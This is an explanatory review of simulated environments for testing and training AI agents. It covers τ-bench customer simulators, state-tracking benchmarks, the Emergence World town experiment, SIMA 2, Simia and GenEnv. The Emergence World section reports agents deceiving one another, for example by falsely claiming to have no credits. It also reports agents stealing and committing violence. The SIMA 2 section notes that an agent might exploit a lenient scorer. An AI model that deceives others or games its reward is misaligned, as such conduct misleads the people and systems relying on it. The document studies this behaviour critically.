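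Telling the model to fill in the fields in English, or translating the text before or after the call, reduced the mismatches but did not restore results to the English level. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that training models on correct examples worked better, substantially improving both the language of the values and the accuracy of the calls. The language of the tool descriptions also matters. In *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of testing to Southeast Asian languages, the average success rate fell from 68% with English tool descriptions to 55% when some were in Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese.

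A shop that tested only in English might choose the wrong agent. In English, Qwen3-Next-80B's error rate is 8 points lower than GPT-5's, and in Chinese it is 18 points higher. If a share c of customers write in Chinese and the rest in English, the two agents make equally many errors when

5.5 + 41c = 13.5 + 15c

which gives c ≈ 0.31. With these tools and this scoring, GPT-5 would be the better choice for any shop where more than about 31% of customers write in Chinese.

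### Code or a language model

The builder must also decide whether the tools' replies come from a working program, which makes the environment executable, or from a language model, which makes it model-played.

An executable environment usually costs more to build and less to run than one simulated by a language model. Suppose, with invented prices, that a working copy of the shop costs $10,000 to build and almost nothing to run, while a language model costs 2 cents per reply. At ten calls per refund, the model is cheaper for up to 50,000 simulated refunds. The model also offers more variety. The gap in building costs may be shrinking, since developers can now generate executable environments automatically. Li and colleagues find well-established methods for checking whether a generated environment works correctly, but much less research on measuring its fidelity.

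Consistency is harder for a language model than for a database. A database stores a refund until someone changes the record, whereas a model without such a record has to infer the current state from the conversation so far. It might confirm a refund and, four calls later, show the same order as unpaid.

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) checked models' predictions against real execution. They had an agent use tools in 191 small programs, such as a fund manager's records or a login system, and recorded the state before and after each call. They chose 400 of these calls, from 167 programs, and gave seven language models the starting state, the call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. A program applied the predicted changes and compared the resulting state with the real one.

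| Changes the call really makes | Calls tested | Models' rates of predicting the new state correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The models almost always recognised when nothing should change, but when something should change, they predicted the whole new state correctly in only 10% to 23% of cases. The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive calls, such as one that marks ten consecutive dates as unavailable.

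The models were often better at writing the reply than at updating the state. For calls that changed the state, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 gave the exact reply 82% of the time but the correct new state only 21% of the time. Such errors can make a test result wrong because the agent sees no sign of them. For example, the simulator might report that it has paid a refund but leave the order marked unpaid, and the evaluator would then fail an agent that had done its job.

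Exact matching overstates some of these errors. In one case, checking a one-time passcode should have changed five fields, including the time of the check. No model got the time right, because it came from the computer's clock when the program ran. Such values appeared in roughly a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes, and in many tests any plausible time would work. Other mistakes could spoil almost any test. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected three valid wildlife observations as duplicates made within a minute of one another, although they were more than 11 days apart. Letting models reason before answering made little difference overall. With reasoning on, five of them correctly predicted the new state for 19% to 25% of the calls that changed something.

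Liu, Hui and colleagues also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model for this task. It predicted the correct state in 45.3% of all cases, against 42.3% for the best of the seven, but in only 2% of cases when a call made five changes. Using it raised the number of usable environments produced by an automatic pipeline from 191 to 204. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular, because the pipeline's quality filter resembles the small model's training data. They also warn that some of the finer groups contain only four to six calls, so a single answer can move a rate by about 20 points. Environments with unwritten rules, they add, would need separate checks.

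The models received the full starting state each time, so the results exclude memory errors, which could lower accuracy over a long run. Even at 72%, the highest rate for calls that make one change, a model would get three such calls in a row right only 37% of the time (0.72³), assuming independent errors. The reference programs were synthetic, so a perfect score would show agreement with a program, not with a real business.

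For the refund agent, the safest arrangement is to keep orders and payments in executable code and use a language model only for text that doesn't alter them, such as a courier's note about a delayed parcel. When a developer has no working copy of a tool, as can happen when replaying recorded sessions, a separate program can at least track the state. The evaluator should also run a sample of calls on the real software where possible, and compare both the replies and the resulting states with those from the simulation.

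### How much detail is enough

An environment needs enough fidelity to support the claim that the evaluator wants to make. Extra detail helps only if it would change the agent's result in a way that matters to that claim. Let ψ be the agent's success rate, and let d be a detail such as customers who write in Chinese. The effect of adding d for agent π is

E(π, d) = ψ(π with d) − ψ(π without d)

To estimate how often an agent fails, a simulation has to include every detail that has a sizeable effect on the failure rate. To rank agents A and B, it only needs the details for which E(A, d) and E(B, d) differ, because a detail that hurts both agents equally doesn't change their order. For example, requests in Chinese raise GPT-5's error rate by 15 percentage points and Qwen3-Next-80B's by 41, so a shop with many Chinese-speaking customers should include such requests in its simulation. If the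 claim is that an agent will never do something, a near-zero average effect is weak grounds for leaving a detail out, because the detail might still trigger the failure once in a thousand cases.

It may seem safer to copy as much as possible. But every addition takes time to build and check, and a fault in the copy can look like a fault in the agent. A builder can instead find the details that matter by changing one at a time:

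1. Write down the claim and the smallest difference that would alter the decision. A shop choosing between two agents might not care about a gap of less than 3 points.
2. List candidate details from real transcripts, error logs, tool descriptions and bills, using the four gaps to check for omissions.
3. Run the agent on a fixed set of tasks, then on the same tasks with one detail changed. Someone should confirm that the change leaves the correct outcome the same, or update the answer key. Repeat the unchanged tasks as well, to see how much the results vary by chance.
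4. Count the tasks whose result changed. If b of n tasks newly fail and c newly succeed, the success rate has fallen by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. If 30 of 200 tasks newly fail and 6 newly succeed, the fall is 12 points with a standard error of about 3.
5. Read the failed runs. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, points out that an agent that never calls a necessary tool and one that ignores the tool's answer can have similar final scores, though they need different repairs.
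6. For an overall failure rate, multiply the effect by how often the detail occurs in real work. Keep the detail if the result is large enough to alter the decision, and for a ranking compare the effects on both agents.

Changing one detail at a time can miss how details interact. Luo and colleagues found that rewording a request caused many extra errors in English but few in fully translated requests, where the language mismatch had already made many calls fail. The two effects therefore can't be added together. Combining details can also cause new failures, as when an agent copes with a vague complaint or a database timeout but not with both. After testing single changes, the builder should test pairs of details that often occur together in the shop's records. The builder should also repeat at least a short version of the procedure for each new agent, since a detail that didn't affect the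 last agent may affect the new one.

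## Simulating customers, colleagues and societies

Ordinary code can simulate a shop's records, but a simulated customer has to answer whatever the agent asks. Most test builders therefore have a language model play the customer, and some who build workplace tests also have one play the agent's coworkers. Researchers have compared simulated customers with real people in some detail, but they know much less about simulated societies, in which agents interact for days without a fixed task.

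### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, designed the customer-service test that most of this research uses. One of its retail tasks shows how the parts fit together:

1. The database holds 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A customer named Mei Davis has received a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair.
2. The agent can reach the database only through 15 tools, seven of which change records. The tools are ordinary code, so the same call on the same records always has the same result.
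3. A written policy tells the agent what it may do. For example, the shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order. The code enforces some rules and leaves others to the agent.
4. A language model plays Davis from a brief. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she'll take whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The model sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it writes a stop marker when it has finished.
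5. A program compares the final database with the correct one. The only change should be the return of the bottle, with the refund going to Davis's credit card. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This check is fast and objective because each brief allows only one correct outcome. To remove ambiguities, the builders ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks that the agent rarely or never completed. But a correct database doesn't prove that the agent followed the policy. The agent could process the return without asking Davis to confirm and still pass.

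Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If c of n trials succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials scores 75% for one attempt but 15/28, or 54%, for two. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Some of this inconsistency may come from changes in the simulated customer's wording.

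Later tests keep the basic design. *T1-Bench* (2026) applies it to a wider range of services. τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, adds telephone support tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as a real caller might restart a router.

### People in place of the simulator

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people, and three different people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

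The researchers rated how closely each simulator resembled people on an index from 0 to 100. The index averages six scores: communication style, how the customer gives information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate and the customer's ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of people with one another, so even a perfect simulator would not be expected to reach 100.

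For each behaviour in the first four scores, the similarity is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives 2 × 15.3/64.3 × 100, or about 48. The same calculation for three other behaviours gives:

| Share of customer turns that | GPT-4o | People | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
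| contain polite words | 49.0% | 15.3% | 48 |
| have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% | 7 |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | 67 |
| change approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | 61 |

GPT-4o's overall index was 71.2. The formula depends only on the ratio of the simulator's figure to the human one, so a simulator that does something twice as often as people scores 67 whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 60% and 30%. It also compares averages, so a simulator that made every customer equally polite could score 100 on politeness even though real customers range from curt to effusive.

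In one product return, for example, a human participant who was asked for identification typed only a name and postcode. When that failed, the participant tried a user ID, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight customer turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method together, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and let the agent add bags to the wrong booking.

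The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people. It was lower with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following their briefs. One of them sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

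A less capable model can be better at simulating customers. GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 on the index, while the much larger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. The most humanlike simulator may also give a less accurate test result than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people by about 8 points on average across difficulty groups, no more than the groups of people differed from one another. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference was about 12 points. A shop that wants to estimate its agent's success rate should therefore look at the success-rate component of the index rather than the overall score.

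Simulators also tended to rate the service higher than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%, but rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

People often disagreed with τ-bench's own check as well. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. The check can still be right in such cases, because a customer may well be satisfied with a refund that broke the shop's policy. A shop that cares about both customer satisfaction and compliance with its policy therefore needs to measure each of them.

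The participants all lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English. A language model also removed conversations in which it classified people's role-playing as poor. One of the researchers checked 51 of its decisions and found that it had rejected 6 of 40 acceptable conversations. If it tended to reject conversations with vague or curt customers, the remaining customers would resemble simulators more closely than people really do.

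### Errors that depend on the task and the customer

*Lost in Simulation* reports that changing only the model that plays the customer can change an agent's score considerably. On all the retail tasks, GPT-4o had a success rate of 67.0% as the agent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who compares two agents' published scores should first check that the same model played the customer in both.

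The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, according to whether the agent had succeeded in none, one, two, three, four or all five of its simulated attempts. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, so the overall gap was only about 5 points. To stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling out, they calculated

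calibration error = Σ wᵢ |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of human attempts at difficulty level i. This gave 15.1 points. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. If an agent fails a task five times in a row, its success rate can only stay the same or rise when it tries again. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by basing difficulty on results from all their simulators, and still found errors of 8 to 34 points.

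The error also varied among customers. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
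| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The difference in success rates remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because the two coincided in their sample. The last row comes from only 22 people. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulator's error was still larger for Indian participants (18.9 points) than for young speakers of Standard American English (13.0 points).

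A single correction can't fix errors like these. If a shop subtracted the average gap of 4.8 points from the simulated 50%, it would predict 45.2% for everyone, which is about 5 points too low for the first group in the table and 6 points too high for the second.

Simulation can also lead developers to focus on the wrong fault. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who had caused each failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually responsible. A shop that relied on simulation might work on improving tool calls when the agent needs to cope better with confused customers. However, some of the human mistakes may have come from misreading the study's brief, which real customers would not have.

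### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

Everyone in these two studies, human or simulated, began with an assigned goal. Davis, for example, always wants to return her bottle, and can't lose interest halfway through or decide that the refund isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that a simulator may sound like a customer without making decisions like one, and that this matters most for agents whose job is to influence a decision.

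Chen had records of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and 793 of them paid. The main test used 374 conversations. Chen gave a language model the parent's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, then asked it to write the parent's next message, repeating this at up to three points per conversation. Another model rated both the real and the simulated message on a five-point scale: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) and deciding to buy (4).

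Among parents who didn't pay, the simulated messages were 0.40 of a stage closer to buying than the real ones, compared with only 0.09 among those who eventually paid. The non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, and considered the offer in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked "How much?" The share of messages in which non-buyers seemed about to buy was 4.3% in both cases, so the simulator exaggerated their interest but not their readiness to buy.

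Chen concludes that simulators fail specifically on customers who won't end up buying. But comparing errors on buyers and non-buyers is flawed, because the simulator has no information about who will eventually pay. Suppose that at the same point in identical conversations, half of real parents write "Busy" and never pay, while the other half ask the price and later pay. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, so it would look too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. Chen treats equal errors in the two groups as the sign of a faithful simulator, but even a perfect simulator's errors would differ between the groups whenever the customer's next message helped predict whether they would pay.

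The results that don't divide customers by outcome are more convincing. Buyers made up about half the sample but 28% of all customers. When the results are weighted to match the full customer base, the simulated messages are still about 0.31 of a stage too close to a purchase. After a sales pitch, customers considered the offer in 45.3% of real messages, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. A developer who relied on the simulator would overestimate how well pitching works. The study covers one matchmaking service, where parents may refuse indirectly out of politeness, and it tests single messages rather than whole simulated conversations.

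For the refund shop, a simulated customer instructed to accept only a refund can test whether the agent follows policy, but it can't show how many real customers will accept store credit instead of money.

### What better prompts changed

To make the simulator behave more like a real customer, Chen gave it explicit permission to be uninterested, curt or impatient. The excess interest among simulated non-buyers fell from 0.40 to 0.10 of a stage, while simulated buyers went from slightly too interested to 0.19 of a stage too reluctant. Chen concludes that the prompt moved the error from one group to the other. But a perfect simulator would also produce this pattern, and the average error was only about 0.02 of a stage when weighted by the real proportions of buyers and non-buyers, so the prompt may have worked better than Chen thinks. A fairer test would group conversations by how promising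 they looked up to that point, which the simulator can see.

Zhou and colleagues tried a broader prompt on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks, and the simulated customer gave less of the information at the start. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, against 6% for people, and emotional turns became rarer despite the instruction. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The broader prompt also made the test less accurate, raising the average error in the agent's success rate from 18 to 29 points.

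Narrower prompts had mixed effects too. In *Lost in Simulation*, limiting the simulated customer's polite words reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Even when a prompt corrects one habit, the evaluator needs human conversations to check whether it also made the agent's score more accurate.

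### A town of ten agents

A simulated customer talks to one agent for a few minutes. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days to study behaviour that might develop slowly or spread between agents. Stanford's earlier simulated town, Smallville, used a single model and ran for up to seven simulated days.

The town has more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and real New York weather and news. Each agent has a profession, a diary, and records of past events and its relationships. Each agent also loses energy constantly and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents can earn, receive from others or steal. Agents can propose laws at the town hall, where a proposal needs 70% of the vote to pass. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools for all three.

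Akkil and colleagues ran five versions of the town. Four each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models.

| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly until the collapse | 4 |
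| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. In most of their deceptions, an agent that had credits told others that it had none and would shut down without help. The count of deceptions excludes 11 statements made in declared experiments in deception. A language model flagged possible lies, and the researchers checked them against the town's records. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town, partly because the model had flagged true reports of theft as made up.

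Raw counts make towns that died early look less deceptive, because their agents had less time to deceive. Ten Claude agents over 15 days make 150 agent-days, which gives a rate of 0.12 confirmed deceptions per agent-day. The Grok agents lived for at most 40 agent-days in total, so their rate was at least 0.10. The Claude town recorded far more deceptions than the Grok town but may not have been much more deceptive.

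Each number comes from one run. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each version several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but they don't give the number of runs and publish only one "representative" run for each version. The ten agents in a town can't count as ten separate trials, because one theft or death affects the other agents. The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is better.

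Their most interesting claim is that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one. For Claude, the share rose from zero to 0.04%, or three crimes in 8,168 actions. But the models' professions also differed between towns. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own town, but in the mixed town there were only three of them, working as a scientist, an intelligence specialist and a designer of new capabilities. The drop could come from the neighbours, the jobs or chance. Even agents with the same model differed greatly, as two of the three Gemini agents committed 91% of the mixed town's crimes and the third committed only three crimes. To separate these causes, the researchers would have to rotate the models through the professions and repeat each arrangement many times.

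The prompts also encouraged conflict. They told agents that they could gain influence through "social dominance", with punching and intimidation among the examples, and then warned that violence was a crime. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". Violence in the simulation may therefore show how a model handles contradictory instructions, not how it would behave in an office where nobody had suggested violence. Survival is also hard to interpret. The GPT-5-mini agents cast no votes, so none can have died by a town vote, and they must have run out of energy. Their deaths show a failure to manage resources, which is little evidence about safety.

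The simulator made at least one error of its own. The mixed town voted to create a new agent named Lux, and the town hall recorded the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing to welcome it.

Everyone who wrote the paper works for Emergence AI, which built the platform. They argue that short tests of single models aren't enough to approve agents for release, and the company benefits if others accept this. Its staff also chose which runs to publish. They released the prompts and logs, which outsiders can use to check the counts, but not to check whether a new run would turn out the same way.

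The experiment gives developers a reason to test agents together, because a group can collapse or deceive its members in ways a test of one agent would miss. But it gives little basis for predicting how often this would happen at work. The four models were cheaper versions, not their makers' best. A company's agents would also have assigned tasks, limited permissions and managers who could stop them, and nobody has compared the town with a real group of agents.

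## Training agents in simulated worlds

Developers who train an agent in a simulated environment hope the improvement will carry over to real work. It will if the agent has learned something that holds in both settings, such as asking for a missing order number, but not if it has learned a quirk of the simulator.

### The case for simulated experience

Models trained mainly on text and images can describe a task well but do it poorly. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), from a Google DeepMind group that trains agents to play video games, reports results for two Gemini models with no gameplay training. The models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks across ten virtual worlds, despite considerable work on their prompts.

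Supporters of simulated training argue that an agent has to practise in many different settings and see the results of its actions. Real-world practice is slow, and mistakes can have serious consequences. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system learning on public roads. They also argue that recorded examples are a poor substitute because their difficulty is fixed, so they may be too hard for the agent to learn from at first and too easy to teach it anything later. A simulated world can let the agent keep trying, give feedback on each attempt, and become harder as the agent improves.

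Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a world from a text description and update the picture as an agent moves through it. Google DeepMind (2024) used Genie 2 to create test tasks that its agents had not met in training. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) argue that such models allow training in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second and retains what it has shown for up to about a minute. Genie 4 followed in October 2026. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*.

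An unlimited number of worlds helps only if they accurately reproduce what the agent needs to learn. According to news.at's *Genie 4*, DeepMind acknowledges that objects can change during longer sessions and that legible text and complex physics are still research problems. A refund agent would learn little in such a world because it needs an order number to stay the same from one screen to the next, but a robot learning to navigate a building might learn much more.

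### What SIMA 2 learned from games

SIMA 2 is a small Gemini model that DeepMind trained further in seven commercial games and three research environments. It learned first from recordings of people playing and then by trial and error. Like a human player, it sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Its success rate in these ten worlds was roughly double that of its predecessor, SIMA 1.

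SIMA 2's results in unfamiliar games are better evidence of general skill. The SIMA Team tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and on 50 types of task in Minecraft. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types, and SIMA 1 completed two. People who had never played these games succeeded at about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks on their first attempts. The SIMA Team warns against comparing these figures directly with SIMA 2's, because people tended to run out of time, while the agent explored poorly.

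SIMA 2's gameplay training did not include Minecraft, but Gemini's original training data already contained information about the game. ASKA is a cleaner test because it only became available in June 2024.

The SIMA Team then let the agent train itself. One Gemini model set tasks, and another watched videos of the attempts and scored them from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the agent at first succeeded at less than a quarter and eventually passed 50 on all of them. The researchers also trained it in urban scenes generated by Genie 3 and tested it in natural ones. For example, it had to find a lollipop in a sweet shop in training and reach a red mushroom in testing. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

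In these experiments, Gemini provided both the training scores and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from behaviour that Gemini scores too highly. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the self-trained agent also did better in a separate check in ASKA. When the researchers gave instructions by hand, it progressed much further through the game than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

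All of these tests took place in virtual worlds, so they don't show how SIMA 2's skills would transfer to a robot. Julian Togelius, a researcher at New York University, was open to the possibility that they would. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he says "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

The training also weakened some of Gemini's other skills. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls such losses modest, but a developer who looked only at game results would have missed them.

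### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation, a method developed by roboticists, varies a simulator's settings during training so that the agent doesn't depend on any one of them. It is more controlled than training in many games, which varies the whole world. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a system to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The system located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp.

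Suppose a robot has to push a block to a mark 50 cm away. A block that leaves the robot's hand at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction between block and table and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The developer doesn't know the real table's friction, so she proceeds as follows:

1. She lists the settings she is unsure of, in this case only friction.
2. She chooses a range that should include the real value, such as 0.3 to 0.6.
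3. Before each simulated attempt, the program picks a value from the range at random without telling the robot.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the robot to raise its average score over the whole range.
5. She tries the trained robot on the real table.

In symbols, the algorithm looks for the agent π that maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, ξ)]

where ξ stands for the randomly chosen settings, R is the agent's score with those settings, and E is the average over the range.

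If friction were always 0.4 in training, the robot could learn a single push that slides the block exactly 50 cm. On a real table with friction of 0.5, that push would stop 10 cm short. If friction varied randomly in training, the same push would send the block anywhere from 33 to 67 cm, so a robot that relied on it would score badly. Training therefore favours a robot that pushes gently, looks at where the block stopped and pushes again. This also works on the real table, because its friction of 0.5 falls within the training range.

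A robot trained on a range of simulated friction values may not work outside that range. On a wet table with a friction coefficient of 0.05, a nudge that should move a block 5 cm moves it 40 cm and might knock it onto the floor. The robot was never penalised in training for pushing too hard on such a slippery surface. A wider range would help, but the robot would need more training and might become too cautious on ordinary tables.

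The real value of every setting also has to fall within its simulated range. If there are ten settings, and each range has an independent 95% chance of including the real value, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Another risk is a setting that nobody thought to vary. If the simulated block can't tip over, the robot won't learn what to do when a real one does, however widely friction varies in training.

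Suppose a refund agent trains with a simulated payment system that confirms every successful payment within 10 seconds. The agent may learn that a longer silence means the payment failed and that it should pay again. That rule is right throughout training, but if the real system sometimes takes 30 seconds, the agent will pay some customers twice.

### Simia: a language model as the environment

Programming realistic tools for every kind of office work takes a lot of labour. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model simulate the tools instead. The paper's system, Simia, does this in two ways.

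In the simpler version, a language model writes complete examples for the agent to imitate. The researchers started with about 5,000 recorded conversations from airline and retail customer service and used a language model to filter out faulty ones. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 or o4-mini one recording at a time, with the available tools and the policy, and asked it to invent a new case. The model wrote the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the tools' replies. A program repaired small formatting errors and discarded examples that used nonexistent tools. This produced 90,000 examples.

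The researchers tested the trained agents on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. An open model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, achieved these average success rates:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 23.8% |
| The original 5,000 examples | 35.7% |
| Simulated examples | 49.3% |
| Simulated examples, then trial and error in a simulated environment | 51.0% |

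The average success rate of a larger open model, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 36.9% to 58.9%, above GPT-4o's 54.2% and just below GPT-4.1's 59.1%. The model was less consistent than these averages suggest. In the retail tasks, it succeeded 61.7% of the time on a single attempt but completed only 38.6% of tasks on all three attempts.

Much of the improvement came from quantity, because simulation can turn 5,000 examples into 90,000. When the researchers compared equal numbers of original and simulated examples, training on the simulated ones worked better on τ²-bench and about as well on two other sets of tests.

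In the other version of Simia, the agent learns by trial and error while o4-mini plays the environment. After each action, o4-mini writes the tool's reply, and at the end it decides whether the agent has succeeded, awarding 1 or 0. The training algorithm, called GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The algorithm makes the behaviour in attempt i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the agent learns nothing from that task.

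The researchers used OfficeBench, a benchmark involving email, calendars and other office programs, to compare this method with training in the benchmark's own software. A 7-billion-parameter model practised on tasks that used one program and was then tested on tasks that used two or three. After learning from simulated examples alone, it completed 57.8% of the two-program tasks. Further practice in the benchmark's software raised this to 60.8%, while further practice in an environment simulated by o4-mini instead raised it to 64.7%. Judging by the published percentages, there were about 51 two-program tasks, so the simulated environment led by two tasks.

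The researchers suggest that o4-mini gave more useful feedback than the original software. When the agent tried to book a meeting at a bad time, for example, the software returned a fixed error message, while o4-mini generated a message saying that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Such hints can speed up learning, but an agent could come to rely on explanations that real software doesn't give. The OfficeBench result suggests that this didn't happen much, since the final tests used the benchmark's own software.

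All these final tests were simulated too. τ²-bench uses invented records, and GPT-4.1 played the customers. The original examples came from the same kinds of airline and retail work as the test. The results show that skills learned in a world written by a language model can carry over to one run by code, but they don't show whether those skills carry over to an unfamiliar business or to real customers.

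### GenEnv: adjusting the difficulty

In Simia, the developer chooses the original examples, and the tasks don't adapt to what the agent has learned. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train a second language model to write tasks of the right difficulty. Both the agent and the task writer start as Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, the task writer produces a batch of tasks along with a way to check the answers, and the agent attempts them. If it succeeds in k of n, its success rate is p = k/n, and the task writer receives the reward

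R = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

where β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from 50%. The agent is rewarded for solving tasks, and the task writer for producing tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

The target is 50% because an agent learns most when it can't predict whether it will succeed. Under simplifying assumptions, Guo and colleagues show that the strength of the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time but only 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time. In their experiment, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 13.8% to between about 40% and 60%, where it stayed for most of the training, while the tasks came to require longer answers.

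They compared the trained agent with the original Qwen2.5-7B on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original model | After GenEnv |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 14.2% | 54.5% |
| BFCL (tool use) | 7.0% | 41.8% |
| API-Bank (tool use) | 61.6% | 79.1% |
| Bamboogle (questions that need several facts) | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| TravelPlanner (planning a trip) | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| Average | 33.0% | 53.6% |

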